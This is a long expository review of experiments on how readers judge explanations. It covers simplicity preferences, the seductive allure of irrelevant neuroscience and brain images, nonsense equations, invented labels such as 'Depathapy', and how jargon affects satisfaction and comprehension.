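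For rare diseases that occur independently, the students who mentioned probability were right. Lombrozo points out the same problem in an earlier experiment, in which people preferred to explain Cheryl's tiredness, weight gain and upset stomach by pregnancy rather than by mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a virus. Pregnancy may have been more probable than three separate causes. She then told people how common each disease was. The frequencies still had to favour two diseases by about four to one before people accepted them over a single disease. People who chose an unlikely single disease also tended to overestimate how common it was. When the figures left no doubt that two diseases were more probable, people did choose them.

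Asking people for an explanation may strengthen this preference. The Psychonomic Society's article describes a study in which five-year-olds favoured a simple cause more strongly if a researcher had asked them why some plants were sick. The effect did not appear in four-year-olds or six-year-olds, so this is weak evidence.

Lombrozo's students chose between rival diagnoses, while the Reddit readers each judged one explanation alone. Treda's diseases always produce their symptoms, so one disease is enough to explain both symptoms, and a second only adds another claim that could be false. The studies in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* suggest that people use simplicity as a clue to how probable an explanation is before considering the evidence, and complexity as a clue to how well it fits the evidence. The preference for simple explanations was stronger when causes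 always produced their effects than when chance played a part, and stronger for physical systems than for social ones.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes combine. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They preferred the simple one most strongly when it explained two separate effects with one cause and the complex one explained them with two causes. The preference was modest when the complex explanation had two causes that produced a single effect only by acting together, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

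Information about probability can also weaken the preference for fewer causes. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes experiments with 2,820 people, who preferred simple causes when they had no statistics about how common or reliable the causes were. When they had such statistics, the preference often shrank or reversed. But *Inside Ockham's Razor*, a survey of this research, lists several studies in which people chose the simpler explanation even though the complex one was more probable.

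Describing how the causes work has a similar effect. In five experiments, Zemla (2023) found that the preference for fewer causes was weaker when explanations included mechanisms. When rival explanations lack mechanisms, people often judge them by which is more likely to be correct. Including a mechanism lets people judge how fully an explanation describes what happened. Mechanisms can therefore change how readers judge additional causes, even though the number of steps in a mechanism did not predict ratings in the Reddit sample.

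Adding steps to an explanation also needn't make it less simple. Researchers originally measured simplicity by counting every cause that an explanation names. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* gives the example of Chris, a patient who is exhausted and losing weight. Chronic fatigue syndrome counts as one cause, so it is a simpler explanation than a separate condition for each symptom. Later work counts only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. If depression caused both Chris's insomnia and poor appetite, the explanation would name three conditions, but only the depression would be unexplained.

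These findings suggest that people will prefer answers with several causes when the question is something like why rents have risen. The causes of rising rents are social, each raises rents only some of the time, and answers usually explain how they work. For a question such as why a lamp won't turn on, people should prefer a single cause, since a dead bulb is enough to explain the problem and a blown fuse as well would be a coincidence.

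## Irrelevant scientific information in explanations

Psychologists have tested the effect of adding irrelevant scientific information, usually from neuroscience, to explanations. Readers often rate an explanation higher when it includes this information. This is called the *seductive allure effect*, after *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), by Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and three co-authors.

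Education researchers use a similar phrase, "seductive details", for interesting but irrelevant material in a lesson, such as a story about a golfer struck by lightning in a chapter on how storms form. They test whether these details reduce what students remember and understand afterwards. Experiments on the seductive allure effect measure only ratings, and a reader can rate an explanation highly without learning from it.

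### Novices, students and experts

The 2008 experiments used 18 established findings from psychology, including the curse of knowledge. Each finding had a good explanation and a bad, circular one, and each explanation came with and without an irrelevant remark about the brain, such as the one about the frontal lobe.

The first experiment had 81 novices. Each rated both good and bad explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without it. Their average ratings, on a scale from –3 to 3, were as follows.

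| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanations | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanations | –0.73 | 0.16 |

Adding irrelevant neuroscience barely changed novices' ratings of the good explanations, but it raised their ratings of the bad ones from unsatisfying to just above the midpoint of the scale. The gap between good and bad explanations fell from 1.59 points to 0.74, though novices still rated the good ones higher.

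The second experiment tested 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course. The irrelevant neuroscience remark raised their ratings of bad explanations too, and a semester of teaching made no detectable difference. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, the 2015 paper that also tested length, notes that these students were more attracted to the neuroscience than the novices were. But with such a small sample, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the course.

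In the third experiment, the remark lowered 48 neuroscience experts' ratings of good explanations from 0.41 to –0.22 and left their ratings of bad ones about the same. If the experts were right that the remark made good explanations worse, the novices' ratings of those explanations should also have fallen, but they stayed steady at 0.86 and 0.90.

### The wording of the bad explanations

The neuroscience version was also longer, which later experiments controlled for, and the added remark changed the grammar. In the plain bad explanation, the curse of knowledge happens *because* people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The restatement of the finding comes right after "because", so the circularity is easy to spot. In the neuroscience version, a remark about the frontal lobe follows "because", and the restatement comes in a separate sentence.

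In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) pointed out that the whole result could be due to readers finding the circularity harder to see. That would also explain why ratings rose only for the bad explanations.

One experiment left each explanation unchanged and put the neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end, so that it wouldn't hide circular reasoning. Ninety-one students each rated 18 explanations. The extra sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points, more than the 0.70-point difference between good and circular explanations, so the effect doesn't depend on hiding the circularity. The sentence raised ratings of good and circular explanations by about the same amount, and students still distinguished them as well as they did without it.

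It is therefore doubtful that neuroscience helps bad explanations more than good ones. The first experiment in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reused the 2008 wording for some of its texts, and its best-fitting model had no interaction between neuroscience and explanation quality. The experiment does give some support to the objection about wording. Neuroscience had a clear effect for two of the four phenomena, babies' arithmetic and sex differences in spatial reasoning. It had little effect for the attentional blink, where all the neuroscience was in the first sentence, separate from the explanation. The researchers suggest that this made it easier for readers to see that the neuroscience was irrelevant.

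### Good and bad explanations side by side

In the second experiment of the 2015 paper, 130 undergraduates and 130 online workers compared explanations of four phenomena. For each phenomenon, they saw a good explanation next to a bad one and picked the more satisfying, or answered that the two were equally satisfying. One group saw no neuroscience in either explanation, another saw it in both, and a third saw it only in the bad one.

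| Which explanations contained neuroscience | Share of trials on which people chose the good one |
|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

People picked the good explanation at least as often when both explanations mentioned the brain as when neither did. They picked it less often when only the bad one mentioned the brain, but still on 52% of trials, compared with the third expected from guessing among three options. The other 48% included answers of "both are equal" as well as choices of the bad explanation.

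The drop came mainly from the undergraduates. Among the online workers, choices in the third group were not significantly worse than in the group that saw no neuroscience. The texts also caused some of the difficulty. For the phenomenon about seeing and imagining an object, the good and bad explanations differed by a few words, and several people said the two seemed to mean the same thing.

People also had to give reasons. The researchers searched the reasons from the two groups that had seen neuroscience, and report that 58% mentioned the brain or something similar. Of these, 84% counted it in the explanation's favour. One person thought an explanation seemed more factual because it talked about "brain parts and stuff". Others were not persuaded, including an undergraduate who objected that naming the frontal lobe only states where the processing happens. These percentages are hard to reconcile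 with the paper's averages for favourable mentions, which are 0.62 out of four reasons for undergraduates and 0.31 for online workers. It is therefore unclear how many people consciously relied on the neuroscience.

### Other sciences

If readers are impressed by science in general, a sentence from genetics or physics should work as well as one about the brain. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested this in three more experiments. One finding was about rotating objects in the mind, and they added to it either a sentence about activity in the parietal and occipital lobes or one about how industrialisation affects the perception of complex objects. In the third and fourth experiments, some readers saw texts with added sentences from natural sciences other than neuroscience. The sentence added to the text on babies' arithmetic gave a formula relating the time an eye movement takes to the distance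 and size of its target.

The table shows how many points neuroscience added compared with each alternative.

| Experiment | Students | Over no addition | Over social science | Over other natural sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 90 | 0.48 | 0.31 | not tested |
| 3 | 96 | not tested | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 108 | not tested | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Explanations with added neuroscience were rated higher than the alternatives in every comparison. Adding social science led to slightly higher ratings than adding nothing in the second experiment, but the difference could have been chance. Explanations with information from other natural sciences were rated 0.20 points higher than those with social science in the third experiment and 0.07 points lower in the fourth, which the team ran online at a different university.

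Prestige doesn't explain this pattern well. The students admired neuroscience most, but they also admired biology, chemistry and genetics far more than sociology, and adding sentences from those natural sciences raised ratings little or not at all. The neuroscience sentences didn't seem better written, either. When another 39 students rated how likely each sentence, on its own, was to appear in a textbook or academic publication, the natural science sentences averaged 5.03 out of 7 and the neuroscience ones 4.57.

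Fernandez-Duque and colleagues prefer another account, in which people think of the brain as the engine of the mind. A sentence about the brain therefore seems relevant to a question about thinking, while a sentence about gene expression doesn't. On this view, readers are judging relevance, which the researchers concede is a legitimate part of an argument's quality, but they mistake the sentence about the brain for a relevant one.

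Their account implies that people's beliefs about whether mind and brain are separate should affect how much neuroscience sways them, but their experiments found no such link. They also didn't test the effect of adding irrelevant psychology, which is even closer to the subject than neuroscience but less prestigious.

### References to a more basic science

Neuroscience may appeal to readers of psychology because it deals with what minds are made of. An explanation is *reductive* if it accounts for something by its smaller parts or by more fundamental processes. For example, a chemist can often explain what a molecule does by describing its atoms. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor ordered six sciences from least to most fundamental: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They proposed that readers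 like any explanation that refers to the next science in this order.

They took four phenomena from each science and wrote good and bad explanations, which experts checked. Half the versions used only ideas from the phenomenon's own science. The others included information from the science below, or, for physics, a mention of smaller particles or more fundamental forces. Versions of the same explanation differed by at most four words. The analysis covered 259 people, who each rated 12 explanations, either all with the added information or all without it.

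One question was why male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, also bob them at other males. The good explanation was that the males are defending territory and the bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one was that they are looking for mates and that bobbing is common in the mating season. The same reductive sentence was used in both and linked aggressive behaviour to testosterone and other hormones.

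Across all six sciences, explanations averaged 1.26 with the reductive information and 1.04 without it, a gap of 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, while good and bad explanations differed by 1.23 points. Explanations in physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience and psychology were rated higher with the added information, but only psychology's gain was statistically significant by itself. Social science explanations averaged lower with added psychology (0.90) than without it (1.13).

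Hopkins and colleagues conclude that people have a general preference for reductive explanations. Their results clearly show this preference for one pair of neighbouring sciences, weakly support it for four more and contradict it for the sixth. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people don't much like explanations about individual persons, so adding neuroscience makes a psychology explanation more appealing, and adding psychology makes a social science explanation less appealing. That may be right, but it is a claim about psychology's reputation, and a general preference for reductive explanations doesn't depend on it.

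The lizard item also shows how hard it is to write irrelevant information. The sentence about hormones is the only part of the bad explanation that mentions aggression, which is the correct answer, so a reader who rated the version with that sentence higher may have noticed a real clue. Consistent with this, reductive information significantly raised ratings of the bad explanations in biology but not the good ones, though the lizards were only one of four biology items.

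People also seem to expect useful answers from the next more basic science. Weisberg and colleagues (2018) gave 82 people descriptions of phenomena like these, without explanations, and asked which of six kinds of analysis would help scientists investigate them. The options ranged from atomic structure to statistics about whole societies. People mostly chose the phenomenon's own field or the next more basic one. If they thought a more basic field was always better, they would have chosen physics for everything. The preference for the next more basic field was especially strong for psychological phenomena, where that field was neuroscience.

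That expectation is sensible, since biologists explain a great deal through chemistry. It misleads readers in the rating experiments because the experimenters made sure that the neighbouring science adds nothing to the explanation.

### Brain images

In 2008, McCabe and Castel reported three experiments in which people read short articles about brain research. Readers rated the scientific reasoning higher when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph, a different kind of activity map or no picture. Writers have often cited this study together with the other 2008 paper, by Weisberg, Keil and their co-authors, but that paper tested the effect of adding text about the brain and used no pictures.

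Later studies did not support the finding about pictures. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, set out to build on it. When their attempts failed, they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, combined the results with the original data, and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence. Hook and Farah described invented findings, such as that obese people have less activity in areas linked to self-control when they look at food, and also found little difference between showing a brain image and showing a bar chart. In the first experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, adding an image to the neuroscience sentence raised ratings by 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

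Most of these experiments tested brain images only alongside text that already discussed the brain. BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) suggests that the image may have added nothing in the replications because the article, about lie detection, was already full of persuasive neuroscience language. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also never showed an image without a sentence about the brain. These results are good evidence that a picture adds nothing to neuroscience text, but they don't show what a picture would do beside text that never mentions the brain.

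Images may still matter in some settings. A KNKX column (2013) describes work by Schweitzer and colleagues in which images had an effect under certain conditions, perhaps when the image is prominent and readers have little other information. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also mention a study of moral judgement in which a brain image without explanatory text made people more willing to accept that biology had determined a criminal's behaviour.

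Farah and Hook called the episode the "seductive allure of 'seductive allure'" because the idea that brain scans are irresistible had itself appealed to people despite thin evidence. Hook told Munoz, who wrote about the work for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, that neuroscience might well have special persuasive power, but not necessarily because of the images.

### The size of the effect

The largest summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications. Väth and colleagues put the total at about 13,800 participants. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by a small but highly statistically significant amount, and the results varied between experiments much more than chance would produce.

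Bennett and McLaughlin found some reasons for the differences. The effect was stronger for neuroscience presented as text than as an image. It was also stronger for ratings of satisfaction and of the reader's own understanding than for ratings of convincingness or the verdicts of mock jurors. Irrelevant neuroscience apparently makes an explanation feel better more than it changes what people conclude from it.

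They also found stronger effects in experiments where the same people saw material with and without neuroscience, perhaps because the contrast makes the plain version look bare. The effect on someone who reads a single answer is therefore probably weaker than many of the laboratory figures suggest.

Väth and colleagues preregistered their online study, publishing their plan before they collected data. The 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The results broadly matched earlier work. Neuroscience information raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and it did so for both good and bad explanations.

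In the published statistical model, being a good explanation roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating. The table shows the factor by which the neuroscience remark changed those odds at each level of expertise, where 1.0 means no effect.

| Expertise | Participants | Odds of a higher rating, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
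| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

For readers with a high school diploma, an irrelevant remark about the brain raised an explanation's rating as much as the explanation being good did. The model treats the effect as changing evenly from one education level to the next, so the figures for the lowest and highest levels are the least certain. A note under the paper's results gives the opposite coding for the neuroscience variable, which would reverse the table, but the note contradicts the paper's text and abstract.

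Some of the experts who had spent years in academia rated explanations that only restated the finding at 2 or 3, the highest ratings available. Väth and colleagues compare this with *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), which recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or in philosophy. Those participants rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones –0.66, with a lot of variation between ratings.

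Adding neuroscience to an explanation can lower its rating even when the raters are not neuroscientists. Väth and colleagues found this in a classroom study of biology and biochemistry students, who rated only the curse of knowledge item, on a scale from –2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one scored close to zero either way. Elsewhere the paper gives the good explanation's averages as 1.56 and 1.00, but the drop is almost the same. In the online study, people with a comparable education rated the versions of this item in the same order. The item is only one of 18, but it is the one that articles about the effect quote most often.

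The newest evidence weakens the broader claim about reductive information. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with materials similar or identical to the original ones. None reproduced the effect. An earlier conference summary of this work, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), also reports that neither the political charge of the topic nor whether readers were liberal or conservative made a difference.

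A student replication had also failed, according to *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in FORRT's replication database. That replication is weak evidence because it also didn't find a significant difference between good and bad explanations, which was very large in the original study. It therefore couldn't be expected to detect the smaller effect of irrelevant scientific information.

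The three experiments by Wilson and colleagues deserve more weight. They bear mainly on the general preference for more basic sciences, which had rested on an average gain of 0.22 points. The narrower finding, that neuroscience improves ratings of psychological explanations, is supported by dozens of experiments. But Wilson and colleagues also suggest that such effects may be changing over time, and the neuroscience effect could have changed too if readers have grown used to headlines about the brain. The classroom data that Väth and colleagues gathered between 2008 and 2022 offer slight evidence against this, since the averages fluctuated from year to year but showed no systematic change.

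## Technical vocabulary

The irrelevant remarks about the brain often used technical terms such as "frontal lobe brain circuitry", so readers may have been responding partly to the difficult words. *Technical vocabulary*, or jargon, means words that specialists use and most lay readers don't know. Experiments on jargon seem to contradict each other. In some, it makes an explanation more satisfying, but in others it makes a text harder to follow and leaves readers less interested in the subject and less confident about judging it.

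### Brain scans and fMRI scans

The third experiment in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* compared plain and technical versions of irrelevant remarks about the brain. For the same four phenomena as before, the researchers wrote one version with everyday words such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and another with many technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Each of 170 people saw only one kind of remark and rated four explanations from –3 to 3.

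Explanations with the technical terms averaged 0.29. The plain and technical explanations together also averaged 0.29, so the plain remarks did just as well. Explanations without any neuroscience averaged –0.03, but that figure comes from people in the first experiment, so the researchers did not assign readers at random between neuroscience and no neuroscience. The comparison between plain and technical remarks doesn't have this weakness, and it shows no sign that the technical terms added anything.

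### An equation that meant nothing

Mathematics can be as hard for outsiders to understand as specialist words. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested the effect of mathematics on 200 American adults who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science, where he suspected that people were too much in awe of mathematics.

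Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers. One was about food sharing among the Meriam of the Torres Strait in Australia, and the other was about how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants. Eriksson added a sentence to one randomly chosen abstract. It contained an equation, presented as a mathematical model of "sequential effects", that he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

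Participants rated the quality of the research in each abstract from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher, on average, they rated whichever abstract had the equation.

| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | –1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
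| All participants | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage was about a fifth of a standard deviation and came from people with degrees outside mathematics, science and medicine. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

Training in mathematics is the obvious explanation for the difference between fields, but Eriksson points out that the groups may differ in other ways. He also did not test a version with an extra sentence in plain words, so some of the advantage may come from the added length, or from the claim that the researchers had built a model, which would count in their favour if true.

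### A name for Randy's tendency

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire*, the chorus applauds a would-be doctor for explaining that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", which is only a name for the effect. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether this kind of name also satisfies ordinary readers.

One study used an invented disorder called Depathapy. In its first experiment, 160 people each read about one odd act. In one story, a man called Randy took an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly told him to. Half the readers were told that Randy had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half were told that he had "Depathapy, a tendency to" do the same things, so the two explanations differed only by the invented word.

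The explanation's average rating was 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Padding raised ratings far less in the experiment on length, so the one extra word is very unlikely to have raised the rating by making the text longer.

Readers who saw the name also thought the tendency was more biological, more likely to have a single cause in everyone who had it, and more likely to make other people behave as Randy did. They blamed Randy less for taking the painting. But they were no more likely to think that experts recognised the disorder or that a doctor had diagnosed it.

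Giffin and colleagues then tested which of these conclusions made the explanation more satisfying. They gave readers of the unnamed version the same information in other words and checked whether the named version was still more satisfying.

| What both versions said | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Randy has a tendency | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| Randy has a condition, defined by the tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 |
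| Randy has a condition that causes the behaviour | 4.08 | 3.74 |

Calling the tendency a "condition" made little difference, but stating that the condition caused the behaviour cut the name's advantage from 0.81 points to 0.34. Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name leads readers to infer a hidden cause, so it adds less once the text mentions one. Since the causal statement gives almost no information about the cause, readers seem to want a sign that one exists even if they don't learn what it is.

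A name may seem to explain more when other people use it. In experiments reported by Hemmatian (2020), 1,054 people judged explanations that used diagnostic labels. They found labels in common use more explanatory, and these labels strengthened their belief that the symptoms had a common cause. This happened even though the explanations were clearly circular and the people who used the labels had contributed no knowledge.

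### What unfamiliar words cost the reader

Researchers who study science communication have mostly found that jargon does harm. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, Shulman and colleagues report an experiment with 650 people in which jargon made a text harder to take in, even when the text defined the terms. Jargon also affected how far readers identified with the science community, which in turn affected their interest in science and their sense of understanding it. A glossary therefore may not undo the harm, because readers have already struggled with the text and may conclude that the subject is not for them.

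In separate research, Scharrer, Bromme, Stadtler and others replaced plain wording with jargon in fairly complete explanations. According to Cruz and Lombrozo's summary, readers find the jargon versions harder to understand regardless of the source, the complexity of the subject or how controversial it is. Plain versions make readers more confident in their own understanding and less inclined to leave the decision to experts.

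Plain wording can also make readers too ready to accept a claim that they ought to check. Lay readers who easily follow a simple account of a medical claim may feel able to decide whether it is true, although the account leaves out most of what they would need to know. The title of a 2012 paper by Scharrer and colleagues, *The seduction of easiness*, refers to this risk.

### Crushed candy

Cruz and Lombrozo noticed three differences between the two groups of studies. Those that found benefits mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the explanations were. Those that found harm replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were. Their 2025 paper reports nine experiments, with 6,698 participants in total, that start by varying these features systematically.

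One of their questions was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was only that crushing the candy can result in visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" (leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron) and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. As in the candle example, a third version replaced plain words with these terms.

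The complete explanation gave each step: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges, and the sugar absorbs the energy and releases it as visible light. Cruz and Lombrozo also wrote a minimal explanation, which gave part of the mechanism. For the question about scented candles, this explanation mentioned "physical, chemical and biological changes" that lead to uncontrolled cell replication but didn't describe them.

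The first three experiments used circular, minimal and complete explanations respectively, with about 735 people in each. Every participant read three explanations on different topics, one in plain words, one with added jargon and one with substituted jargon. The table gives the estimated rating of the plain text on the seven-point scale and how much jargon changed it.

| Rating | Explanation | Plain text | Jargon added | Jargon substituted |
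|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Satisfaction | Minimal | 3.91 | –0.02 | –0.31 |
| Satisfaction | Complete | 4.40 | –0.08 | –0.39 |
| Comprehensibility | Circular | 4.25 | –0.10 | –0.48 |
| Comprehensibility | Minimal | 4.82 | –0.60 | –0.94 |
| Comprehensibility | Complete | 5.23 | –0.55 | –0.83 |

The changes of –0.02, –0.08 and –0.10 are too small to distinguish from zero, but the others are clear. Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. When an explanation included even a partial mechanism, adding jargon did not help, and substituting jargon for plain words lowered satisfaction. This resolves most of the conflict between the earlier studies, which had tested jargon on different kinds of explanation.

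According to the paper's discussion, jargon makes explanations less comprehensible however complete they are. The table supports this for substituted terms, and for added terms except in circular explanations. In those, readers could still read the plain sentence, which gave them very little to understand.

Explanations that substituted jargon were rated about 0.3 points less satisfying than explanations that added it. This held at all three levels of completeness, so the difference is not limited to circular explanations.

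Adding jargon raised readers' ratings of circular explanations only to about 3.5, below the 3.9 for a plain minimal explanation and the 4.4 for a plain complete one. The comparison is rough because different people rated them, but the topics and the question were the same. An author who knows the mechanism does better to explain it in plain words than to hint at it in technical ones.

Rogers and Shulman (2025), in *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading*, a commentary on these experiments, argue that scientists who write for the public face a dilemma, because technical language conveys precision and authority but simple language is clearer. For satisfaction, at least, the dilemma disappears once the explanation is complete, since adding technical terms to complete explanations did not make them more satisfying and lowered their comprehensibility by more than half a point.

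### Filling the gaps

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice when an explanation lacks a step and assume that an unfamiliar term supplies it. For example, readers can see that something is missing from the claim that crushed candy gives off light because it has been crushed. If the text says that charged leptons collide, they take the collision for the missing step, even if they don't know what a lepton is. A complete explanation has no missing step for the terms to supply.

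In one study, 1,014 people read explanations on five topics and rated the gaps in each from 1 (no gaps) to 7 (many or large gaps). Half read circular explanations and half read complete ones. Jargon raised satisfaction with the circular explanations by 0.80 points but did not change satisfaction with the complete ones. It also made explanations seem to have fewer gaps, more so for the circular ones.

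They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. About 0.48 points of the effect on circular explanations passed through the ratings of gaps, and 0.37 did not. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each reader rated gaps and satisfaction one right after the other on the same page, and a reader who likes an explanation for some other reason may also report fewer gaps.

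Readers might also have learned something from the terms, so Cruz and Lombrozo scrambled the letters to rule this out. For example, they changed "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" to "dryholysis and egenacidosis" in an explanation of why food waste in landfills produces greenhouse gases. The 509 people in this experiment still found circular explanations more satisfying, and less full of gaps, when they contained scrambled terms.

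Another 1,012 people each rated one explanation that looked like a post on X. This time Cruz and Lombrozo also removed any word that could help a reader, such as "repair" in "base excision repair", which became "bensatonicity". Nonsense words again made circular explanations more satisfying.

The effect shrank, though. Adding together the parts that did and didn't pass through gaps gives the following totals.

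| Words added to circular explanations | How people saw them | Total effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Real terms | One explanation with jargon and one without | 0.85 |
| Scrambled terms | One explanation with jargon and one without | 0.42 |
| Invented terms, fewer of them | One post with or without jargon | 0.29 |

With nonsense words, the ratings of gaps accounted for nearly all of the effect. Real terms seem to have an additional effect, perhaps because readers recognise parts of them or have seen them in serious contexts. The last row is the closest to ordinary reading, but these readers had just looked at two other posts, one with jargon and one without, which Cruz and Lombrozo included partly to make them more sensitive to jargon. The effect could be even smaller for someone who reads a single post without this preparation.

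The gap-filling account is also consistent with the brain-scan results. An explanation that mentions "brain scans" in plain words already seems to supply a cause, so the terms "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" add nothing. Similarly, the name Depathapy helped less once the text said that Randy's condition caused his behaviour.

### Expertise as a rival explanation

The simpler account that readers trust authors who sound like experts doesn't fit Cruz and Lombrozo's results. They asked the same 1,014 people how much expertise the source seemed to have, and jargon raised this rating for circular and complete explanations alike. If perceived expertise made explanations more satisfying, jargon should have made the complete ones more satisfying too, but it didn't.

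That is evidence that perceived expertise isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. Jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones. As Cruz and Lombrozo acknowledge, readers can also judge a complete explanation by its mechanism or plausibility. Readers have little besides the author's apparent expertise by which to judge a circular one, so that expertise may influence them more, as Petty and Cacioppo's theory would predict.

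The name Depathapy raised satisfaction without making readers think that experts recognised the disorder, which suggests that an empty term can work without borrowed authority. But Hemmatian's results suggest that a term works better when a community uses it. The two accounts are compatible, because an expert's apparent choice of a term might be what leads a reader to assume that it fills the gap. A more direct test would vary the source while keeping the words the same, but no experiment in the paper did this.

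### Making readers notice the gap

If jargon works by hiding gaps in an explanation, exposing those gaps should weaken its effect. Cruz and Lombrozo had 1,026 people rate an explanation, answer a question about it and then rate it again. When the topic was scented candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. The answer was in the complete explanation but not in the circular one. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the question.

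Going by the published coefficients, jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.95 points before the question and about 0.55 points after it. The drop was associated with an increase in the gaps that people reported. Because Cruz and Lombrozo changed how noticeable the gaps were, this experiment is better evidence for their account than the mediation analysis alone.

In this experiment, jargon also made complete explanations slightly more satisfying, by 0.13 points, which it had not done before. That difference did not detectably depend on the question.

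Having to explain the phenomenon had a similar effect. Another 512 people read four circular explanations, two with jargon and two without, and then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon. Afterward, their satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for the jargon versions and rose by 0.13 for the plain ones. The advantage of jargon roughly halved, from about 1.1 points to about 0.5, but it persisted even after people had tried and often failed to use what they had read.

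Reading jargon also made people think better of their own abilities. They expected other readers to rate the explanation they were about to write higher if they had just read one with technical terms. Yet among the 374 people whose written explanations met the researchers' standards, only 22.3% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any.

In the last experiment, 421 new participants rated what those people had written. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read plain texts. Explanations that dropped it scored only 0.14 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Technical terms can apparently still impress readers when someone repeats them secondhand. But the experiment didn't control who remembered the terms, and those who did may have been better at explaining things in general.

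People in every group underrated their own explanations, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that jargon would make people overrate theirs. They found a problem only in an unplanned analysis, which checked whether people who expected higher ratings actually got them. Among people who had read jargon and then left it out, expectations before writing were almost unrelated to the ratings they received (a correlation of 0.06). After writing, the correlation rose to 0.16. Among people who had read plain explanations, it rose from 0.15 to 0.30. In both groups, people predicted their ratings better after writing, but still not well.

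All nine experiments recruited people online and used at most five topics, chosen because they were unfamiliar. Cruz and Lombrozo say that their results probably depend on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant, so more sceptical readers might respond differently. The experiments measured how people rated explanations, not what they did with them afterwards.

Some of the ratings can be interpreted as either good or bad. An earlier conference summary of the first three experiments, *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, lists the effect on deference to experts among the harms of jargon. The 2025 paper describes the same tendency to want an expert's advice before deciding as arguably beneficial.

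### What readers think of the writer

A reader may dislike a text but still admire its author, or the reverse. In *Jargon Jinx*, McCarthy and Keil asked adults and children to judge people who taught others how to repair an unfamiliar mechanism. Jargon may be a sign of expertise, but children as old as nine failed to consider that a beginner can't follow it. Adults generally understand that an expert can be a bad teacher, but it is less clear whether they remember this when they rate an explanation, given how jargon affects satisfaction.

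Research on everyday vocabulary, including Oppenheimer's 2006 paper on needlessly long words, suggests that difficult writing makes its author look worse. According to Markowitz's *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), this work shows that readers think scientists who write "job" are more intelligent than those who write "occupation". In his own experiments with scientific summaries, however, readers judged scientists less intelligent when the summaries were simpler.

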